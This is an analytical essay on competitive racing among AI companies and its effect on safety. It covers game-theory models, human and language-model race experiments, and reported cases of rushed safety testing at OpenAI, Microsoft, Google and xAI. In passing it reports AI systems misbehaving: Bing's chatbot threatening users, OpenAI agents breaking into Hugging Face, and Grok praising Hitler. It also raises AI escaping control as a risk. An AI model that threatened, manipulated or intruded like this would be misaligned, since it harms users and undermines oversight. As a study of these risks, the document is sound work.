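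Whether a company supports a rule that would take away its lead is also evidence of its motives. A limit on only the most capable models would let rivals catch up, so a leader that accepted one would be giving up an advantage. Lobbying spending is weaker evidence. News Anyway cites a report that Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but a company would do that whether it was worried about catastrophe or competitors.

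Even a selfish motive would not make the policy wrong. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition, but that says nothing about whether alcohol is harmful.

### Whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who think a slowdown is hopeless describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. Suppose two companies each earn 50 if both slow down and 30 if both race. If only one races, it earns 80 and the other earns 10. Each company will race, because racing earns it 80 instead of 50 if the other slows down, and 30 instead of 10 if the other races.

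Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, objected to this picture in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. If AI might kill everyone, the people at the company that wins the race might die too, and the payoffs have to include that risk. Suppose that in the example, racing by either company carries a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 40 on average, so a company that expects its rival to slow down should also slow down. But if it expects its rival to race, it should race too, because the danger is the same either way and it would get an average of 15 by racing and 5 by slowing down.

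Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result with a more detailed model. Two companies that care only about profit choose how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. When this risk is low, the companies race. When it is intermediate, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, racing is no longer stable.

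The simplest version of the model has a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety. If the companies start level with safety, pacing together is worth more than racing together when

annual risk of disaster > (1 − g) × (α − β).

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that both would get from racing. If racing at full speed raised both companies' profits by 4% a year and safety research moved at half that speed, a disaster risk above 2% a year would make pacing the better choice for both, though they might still race if neither trusted the other.

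Grace's objection therefore weakens the claim that companies are bound to race, without assuming that they are generous. The objection is weaker if the companies disagree about the danger. In the earlier example, a company that puts the chance of disaster at 20% values racing alone at 64, so it will race even against a careful rival. The least worried company may then determine how fast the others move.

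### Dangers that customers cannot see

Customers learn about a product from its failures. A business that sends an AI model 10,000 requests a day will soon notice a fault that occurs once in every 1,000. It cannot learn about the risk of a rare catastrophe the same way. If a laboratory's work carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. During that time, a careless laboratory may look as safe as a careful one and may release better models sooner.

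The threat of losing money is also too weak. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders can lose only a tenth of that amount, and if the accident kills everyone, nobody will be left to sue. The remaining danger is a hazard externality, meaning it falls on other people, so the company has little financial reason to prevent it.

Financial markets similarly fail to reflect some risks. Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026) answered in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people concerned about safety had given him mostly optimistic investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia shares, and that it had paid off. AI could make investors rich for years before it caused a catastrophe. Someone who bet on human extinction could never collect, so high share prices are poor evidence that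 it won't happen.

Defenders can reply that smaller accidents will come first. OpenAI's agents did real damage when they broke into Hugging Face, for example, and a company that keeps having such accidents may lose customers and staff. Thorbecke suggests that American companies may be realising they cannot please investors with products too dangerous to release. This commercial pressure would be a good safeguard if the worst dangers were larger versions of earlier ones, but a much weaker one against an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control.

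Another reply is that governments make mistakes too, and a bad rule imposes the same mistake on every company. News Anyway quotes Altman making a broader claim, that trading liberty for safety has always been a long-term net loss for humanity. That is hard to believe of every safety law, since few airline passengers would want governments to stop licensing pilots. The risk of bad rules is a good reason to design them carefully, but it doesn't give companies a financial reason to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm others.

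### Chinese companies begin to compete on safety

China's AI industry is a recent test, because its companies compete fiercely and many release open models. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 3.6% of which, about 31, came with a developer's safety report. On 1 December she wrote that this was changing. Tencent had published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for extreme risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

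Other companies changed the products themselves. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu ran security reviews before releasing GLM 5.3 in stages. Alibaba added safeguards to its latest leading model and kept the more powerful version closed, though a company may also keep a model closed to charge for it.

It is hard to give competition most of the credit, because the companies had competed for years while publishing almost no safety reports. That changed as Chinese officials were planning legislation for the full life cycle of AI, and after a government framework in September had added loss of control to its list of risks. Thorbecke points out that the Communist Party has little reason to tolerate machines that could threaten its power. The companies may have published because they expected the government to require it, though once Tencent had published independent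 tests, its rivals had a commercial reason to do the same.

The Chinese measures are also relevant to Cowen's warning that America's enemies won't put brakes on AI. Thorbecke thinks such safety work undermines the argument that the United States cannot slow down because of China. The measures show that Chinese companies will take some precautions, but a company can test a model, or remove some of its hacking abilities, while still building the next one as fast as it can.

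## What models and experiments say about racing and safety

A company that tests its latest model carefully while building the next one at full speed is still racing, and critics of racing expect the testing to suffer eventually. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains how this could happen. One company cuts its safety testing to release a model sooner, which improves its position relative to its competitors. The others then cut their own testing to keep up. All the companies end up in much the same positions as before, but they have done less safety work than any of them wanted.

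This leaves open how much safety work the companies would give up, and whether a longer lead or fewer rivals would help. Researchers have tried to answer these questions with mathematical models and, more recently, by having people and language models take part in a simplified race.

### How a close rival limits safety

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which measures how fast it could go if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 − s.

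A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to that rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, suggests that a company might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because coming first may not bring a great advantage, or because the disaster may threaten the wider economy.

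Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by D = 0.2, and that e = 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its rival can win by choosing slightly less than 0.6, which makes up the 0.2 it is behind. The rival then has almost a 60% chance of a payoff of 1. If it lets the leader win, it has an 80% chance of a payoff of 0.5, which is worth only 0.4, so it will overtake. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety until overtaking stops being worthwhile, which happens when

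s − D = s × (1 − e), or s = D / e.

The left side of the first equation is the rival's expected payoff from overtaking the leader, and the right side is its expected payoff from letting the leader win. In this example the leader chooses s = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If its lead were 0.4, it could choose s = 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be 20%. A leader can take every precaution if its lead is at least e.

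Both teams do badly when the lead is small. If the rival could make a binding promise not to overtake, the leader would choose s = 1, and the payoffs would be 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the rival. With a lead of 0.2 and no such promise, the leader can expect only 0.4 and the rival 0.2.

The formula supports Hassabis's original belief that a laboratory needs a lead to work safely. It also implies that the founders' feelings about each other affect safety, because e measures how bad a team thinks a rival's success would be. Brockman's remark that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies suggests a low e, while the fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis suggests a high one. If e = 1, meaning that a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2. A founder who warns that a rival must not win may therefore make the race more dangerous,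 even if the warning is sincere.

### More teams and more information

The effect of extra teams depends on how much their capabilities vary. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams are added. If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the average chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/((n + 1)e), as long as μ is no larger than e. With μ and e both at 0.5, the chance is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

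This race is safer if no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Each team then chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. With the same figures, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. When two teams know they are almost level, each can win the race with a small cut in safety, so they undercut each other until little safety is left. Teams that don't know how close they are have less reason to make a small cut, because it probably won't change the result.

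Extra teams make little difference at either extreme. If μ is much smaller than e, disaster is almost certain even with two teams. If μ is much larger than e, capabilities vary so widely that a small cut in safety seldom changes who wins. For example, with μ = 2 and e = 0.5, up to four teams that knew nothing about one another would all take full precautions.

The result about information is a weak argument for secrecy, because each team in this model chooses once and can't respond to the others. Companies may be able to watch and respond to each other over several years, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. False information can also be worse than none. If a leader with a true lead of 0.4 believes its lead is only 0.1, it will choose a safety level of 0.2 when it could have chosen 0.8 without losing the race. Musk's advice to overestimate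 competitors risks this mistake.

### Does safety always slow a laboratory down?

The 2016 model is built on the assumption that safety work slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same claim about the real world, calling it "faster and easier" to develop AGI without regard for safety. Skipping safety work saves time if the work has no other use. But it often has commercial use too, because a model that ignores its instructions or deletes a customer's files is hard to sell as well as dangerous.

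*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. In principle, companies could even spend more on safety research than is best for society, if it pays better than other research.

Suppose the first 0.3 of safety in the 2016 model does not slow a team down, because it also makes the product better. In the original model, two evenly matched teams cut their safety to zero and disaster is certain. In the changed version, neither team gains by going below 0.3, so the chance of disaster falls to 70%, but competition still removes all the safety that slows a team down.

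*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds signs that leading companies neglect catastrophic risks because they are under short-term pressure to win the market, even though careful work might serve their long-term interests. The people running them may also believe that whoever reaches AGI first will decide the fate of humanity, which would give them a reason to take risks that an ordinary business would refuse.

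The single number s does not distinguish between these kinds of safety. A model that treats every precaution as a competitive disadvantage will overstate how much racing reduces the safety work that customers want, but it may be about right for work on dangers that customers cannot see.

### Splitting the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects safety. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

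One company with 100 units of resources and no rivals might spend 40 on speed and 60 on safety. If ten companies have 10 units each, each of them might spend 7 on speed, because a little more speed takes some of the prize from nine rivals. The industry then spends 70 units on speed and 30 on safety, though its resources have not changed. (These figures are invented and the model's own split depends on its assumptions.)

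The model also has a critical number of firms, below which each firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. When there are more firms than that, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda says they do so "because other firms are racing," in an explanation from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

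Suppose ten equal firms are racing, AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 50. Each firm has a one-in-ten chance of winning and a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so it can expect 5 from the prize and a loss of 25 from catastrophe, or −20 overall. If it drops out and the danger stays the same, it can expect −25. Each firm therefore does better by staying in, although all ten would prefer that nobody raced.

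This may explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. It also gives them a selfish reason to support regulation, since a rule that binds everyone would relieve them of the pressure to keep up.

More resources per firm always bring AGI closer. They also raise the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is above the critical number, but lower it when there are fewer firms, because each can do more safety work alongside its work on capability. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

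The fixed pool is a strong assumption, because a new laboratory can bring new money into the industry. Some of the money from Anthropic's share sale, for example, would probably not have gone to OpenAI or Google instead. New money could make an extra laboratory worse for safety by speeding up the whole field, but it could also pay for safety research that nobody would otherwise have done.

Treating every firm alike also excludes Anthropic's founding argument, which is that a more careful company can change how the others behave.

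Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a publicly funded project designed to put safety before speed could improve outcomes, partly by encouraging private competitors to be more cautious. In their model, an extra competitor can therefore help if its aims really are different.

### When a greater danger does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which companies do not slow down, however great the danger becomes. The risk of catastrophe threatens every company equally, so it lowers the value of winning and losing in the same proportion and does not affect their decision.

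If winning is worth 80 and losing is worth 10, a 50% risk of catastrophe reduces their expected values to 40 and 5, and a 90% risk reduces them to 8 and 1. Winning remains eight times as valuable as losing. This holds only if the risk is the same no matter who wins or when. A company that can make catastrophe less likely by holding back has a reason to do so, and that reason gets stronger as the danger increases.

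*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about states, adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, restraint can also reduce the danger by making the opponent less likely to race. The disagreement is largely about how much difference one competitor can make by slowing down.

### Gan's comparison of racing with a common rule

The economist Li Gan studies that question quantitatively in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 working paper. He models a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. It uses another 5% for safety research and the remainder to serve customers.

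The laboratories go faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. They are competing for commercial leadership, and arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning it. Each laboratory also ignores the danger that its speed creates for its rivals' businesses (the hazard externality), so with three laboratories, each counts only a third of the danger it adds.

Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay:

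racing hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, set at 0.25%. The prize is a share π of the industry's value, set at one half, and κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. At Gan's value for κ, 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The hurdle for three laboratories is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, the industry's hurdle is only 0.25% a month, because all the laboratories arrive at the same time, so none can win the prize by being faster, and the industry takes all the danger into account.

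| Case in Gan's model | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
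| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The figures for three racing laboratories are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. He then set κ so that spending half would be each laboratory's best choice. The model calculates the other rows from these assumptions, so it is not evidence that a real race would take 18 months or that a real agreement would lengthen it to 69 months.

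The common rule is also extreme, leaving only six chips in every 10,000 for capability research. The takeoff still ends because computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months the laboratories have almost 3,000 times as much. Politicians and investors would be more likely to accept a delay of up to a year, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

Gan also divides the extra danger between two causes, the contest itself and the laboratories' failure to count all the danger from their own research. The contest's share depends on which cause he removes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If he first makes each laboratory count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The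 average of the two shares is 65%. Neither order is correct, because the two causes strengthen each other when a laboratory that ignores most of the danger has more reason to chase the prize.

The result also depends on the assumed danger of racing. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69% of the improvement when Gan removes it first, 20% when he removes it second, and 44% on average. Below about 12%, the model can explain without a contest why laboratories spend half their computing power on research. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5% to 10%. He argues that his figure should be higher because it assumes a takeoff at full speed, but with the survey figures, his model does not support blaming the contest.

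### What would slow the race in Gan's model

Adding laboratories raises the hurdle, because each one takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to beat. In the model, each laboratory spends 50% of its computing power on capability research when there are three, and 95% when there are four. The four spend the other 5% on safety and serve no customers, which is possible only because the model leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff. A real company that abandoned its customers would soon struggle to pay for its computers, so the result probably exaggerates how much a fourth laboratory would speed up the others.

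In those calculations, the industry's total danger at any given speed stays the same as laboratories join. Gan also tries a version in which every new laboratory adds its own danger. Existing laboratories may then slow down, but the total risk still rises as the number of laboratories grows from one to five.

Gan finds that open publication would slow laboratories down. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the race would end. Each laboratory's research would also speed up all the others, so each would take account of all the danger it added. They would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without the rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read it. His result also applies to laboratories that all fear catastrophe, whereas Sutskever worried in 2016 about an unscrupulous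 group that would use OpenAI's research and skip the safety work.

One laboratory acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule binding all three. If it cuts its capability research to the level set by the rule, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve. That is still a large reduction for one company to achieve, though the company would probably lose the prize.

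When one of three laboratories shows slightly more restraint, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a laboratory would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. UChicago Harris describes Bueno de Mesquita's model more hopefully, saying that when one competitor makes a convincing commitment to slow down, the others slow down too.

Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in the model it does not slow the race.

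The Accord could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The laboratories would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research to 75%, again leaving nothing for customers. Even so, a reduction of 21 percentage points would be considerable for a voluntary agreement. The model does not cover how well auditors detect problems or what companies do about them, so it cannot be used to judge whether the Accord's audits would achieve this reduction.

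### A race for a few pounds

People may not behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and asked them to play companies in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

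The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. A player who never chose Unsafe faced no risk.

Even in the most dangerous version of the game, players have an incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7.

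Players chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also predicted that players' appetite for risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no clear evidence that it did. Players do appear to have chosen Unsafe more often in the 10% version, but the researchers added that version later, and a much larger share of its players came from South Africa.

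When the researchers explored the data afterwards, they also found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For someone who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the effect would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. In the researchers' preplanned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect was less than half as large and fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

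The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round where both players chose Safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a round where a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore offers only tentative support for the idea that laboratories cut corners because they are falling behind.

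The experiment also cannot show that competition made people less safe, because every player had a competitor. To test that, the researchers would need to compare these players with people who faced the same risks and rewards alone. And because the setback hurt only the winner, nobody had to decide whether to endanger others.

A game played for a few pounds can still test whether people respond to incentives as a theory predicts. The researchers modelled a population in which successful strategies spread. In the model's reference version, almost everyone chooses Unsafe when the maximum risk is 60% and Safe when it is 90%, but the real players chose Unsafe equally often at both risk levels. The game is much weaker evidence about executives, who have advisers, months to think and reputations to protect, but may also have billions of dollars at stake.

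### Language models play the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han later joined a larger group that had AI systems play the game. The group's paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), compared 340 human players with seven language models, each of which played 60 times. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

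The players behind these averages responded differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was highest. That is close to the best strategy given the payoffs, since in a nine-round game with a 10% maximum risk, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect a slightly higher payoff than two who always choose Safe. People changed their behaviour far less in response to the maximum risk.

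The effect of falling behind varied as well. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when the researchers told it to act like someone who enjoys risk, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). This reversal may be misleading because choosing Unsafe moves a player forward, so the most reckless players tend to be in front. The same problem affects the human experiment.

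Adding competitors did not steadily increase unsafe play. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano, the only other model in these races, chose it 84% to 87% of the time. These results are weak evidence against the mathematical models, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

The instructions had the largest effect. In the models tested with a range of personalities, changing the description from very cautious to very fond of risk increased unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that asked such a model for advice on a real race might get an answer that depended mostly on how the company had described itself.

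It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It was right 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% when working out how a move would change the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. Larger models may do much better, but a model's choice of Safe is poor evidence of caution unless the model can also work out the likely consequences of choosing Unsafe.

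## How competitive pressure has affected safety work

Evidence of what OpenAI or Google did when a rival was about to release a model has to come from the companies' own decisions, not from a game played for a few pounds. That evidence is patchy because the companies seldom publish their testing schedules or internal arguments. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fierce competition may distort how a laboratory weighs the benefits and drawbacks of being careful, even when it can profit from safety. Particular cases are needed to determine whether competition outweighed the incentive to be safe.

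A convincing case that competition weakened safety work has three parts: a company shortens or drops a safety step that it had promised or would normally take, a rival makes a move at about the same time or seems about to, and a document or witness connects the two. The connection matters most because some rival is nearly always about to release something, so timing alone is weak evidence.

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

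Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Within days it had threatened some users and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five questions, explaining that very long conversations could confuse the model.

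Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose in 2024 that Microsoft had tested the new Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it after Roose's article came out.

In April 2023 the New York Times quoted an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He thought the first company with a product could win in the long term, and that its lead was sometimes a matter of weeks.

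The evidence that competition led Microsoft to skip a safety step is suggestive at best. Microsoft's unapproved tests were already under way in November 2022, when a user in India complained about the chatbot's rudeness. That was a week before ChatGPT came out and more than two months before Bard, so neither release can explain why Microsoft began the tests without approval. Schillace's email shows how one executive thought, but it does not show that Microsoft cut a particular test.

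### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it did not cover computing power that OpenAI acquired later. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and went on to use 1,000 units over the next four years. It could have kept its promise by giving the team 20 units, or 2% of the total. (These figures are invented.)

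Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never come close to getting 20%. About half a dozen people told the magazine that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. By then Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right, that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and that it was committed to doing it.

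Leike ran the team and put his name to the complaint, which makes him a much better witness than an anonymous source. But he blamed OpenAI's focus on products and did not mention a rival. He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, so an honest disagreement may be part of the explanation. Sutskever's vote to remove Altman in November 2023 probably hurt the team too.

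The OpenAI case is good evidence that commercial work crowded out safety research, but weaker evidence that competition between labs did. The two causes are hard to separate when chips are scarce. Chips used to serve ChatGPT customers are not available for alignment research, and OpenAI had more reason to keep those customers happy once Google and Anthropic were offering alternatives.

### GPT-4o and Google's conference

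OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a new model, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic dangers into a single week. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before its staff knew whether the model was safe to release.

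That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to present the model before Google's conference and draw attention away from their larger rival. Safety staff had nine days to test the model, worked up to 20 hours a day, and had no time to double-check their results. According to the Journal's sources, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs.

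OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the GPT-4o launch had been stressful for its teams. In August it published a report that rated the model's persuasive ability as "medium", the highest rating its rules allowed for a release. By OpenAI's account, therefore, longer tests would not have stopped the launch.

This case has all three parts and is the strongest of the early ones. Its main weakness is that the witnesses are anonymous and some were clearly unhappy with the company. Inexperience also played a part. GPT-4o was an early test of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had adopted five months earlier, and the Journal reported that researchers had to do more thorough testing than they had planned. Poor planning can explain why the work took longer than expected, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's decision to keep the launch date.

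### Shorter tests and late reports in 2025

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangers, compared with several months for GPT-4 two years earlier. Some testers had less than a week to examine a model called o3. Eight people familiar with the tests described them as less thorough, and the newspaper linked the change to OpenAI's need to keep its competitive edge. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

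OpenAI responded that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is plausible for tests that a computer can run thousands of times an hour, but less convincing for tests in which a biology expert spends weeks finding out what a model can be persuaded to do. Several witnesses described the shortened testing, but no single move by a rival explains its timing, so this case is slightly weaker evidence of competitive pressure than the case of GPT-4o.

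OpenAI's testing has since compared well with its rivals'. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades nine AI companies, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and used a variety of outside testers. The Institute still recommended that OpenAI examine the dangers of using a model widely inside the company before doing so.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and dangers. It published a short card three weeks later. In August, sixty British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the safety promise it had made at the Seoul summit. Google said it had kept its commitments and published such documents when a model left the experimental stage.

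A late document does not prove that anyone skipped a test. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry, and that it had tested this one for safety. She linked competition to the pace of releases but not to the missing card, so the evidence that competition caused the omission is weak. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the Institute published its previous index in December 2025, DeepMind promised to keep improving safety "at pace with capabilities". By then, DeepMind had extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models it uses internally.

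xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X. It published no safety report with the new model. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission in public, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. xAI published a report six weeks later. It had also missed its own May deadline for a final version of its safety framework.

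No document or testimony links these delays to a rival, so they are weak evidence about racing, though fairly good evidence of low effort. Musk's tastes are at least as good an explanation as competition. When xAI introduced Grok in 2023, it advertised that the chatbot would answer "spicy questions" that other AI systems rejected. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute could find no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, or of a procedure linking test results to release decisions. xAI had responded to the institute's previous index with "Legacy media lies," apparently an automated reply.

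These cases probably overstate how often companies give way to competitive pressure, because they became public through complaints, and people don't leak news of tests that took as long as planned. In July 2025, for instance, Altman postponed an open model, saying that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. A Chinese rival, Moonshot, released a strong open model, Kimi K2, on the same day, so OpenAI had a competitive reason to hurry but didn't. Claims of restraint need the same standard of proof as claims of giving way, though, and OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve a model that no longer looked impressive beside Moonshot's. No document shows which reason counted for more.

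### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also written competition into their safety policies. Each has made a conditional commitment, a safety promise that the company may loosen if its rivals do not keep to the same standard.

| Policy | When the company would hold back | How rivals affect the promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No release of a model with "High" dangerous abilities without safeguards; no further development at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
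| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | No general release of a model with critical abilities until a company body accepts the case that it is safe | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | Delay of a "highly capable" model if Anthropic is clearly in the lead, or if all its close rivals are careful | The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |

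OpenAI attached the most conditions to its escape clause. Before loosening a requirement, it would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce what it was doing, and judge that loosening the requirement would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. But OpenAI would make these judgments itself, and the Future of Life Institute complains that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers. The Institute could not tell which body at DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against the wishes of senior management.

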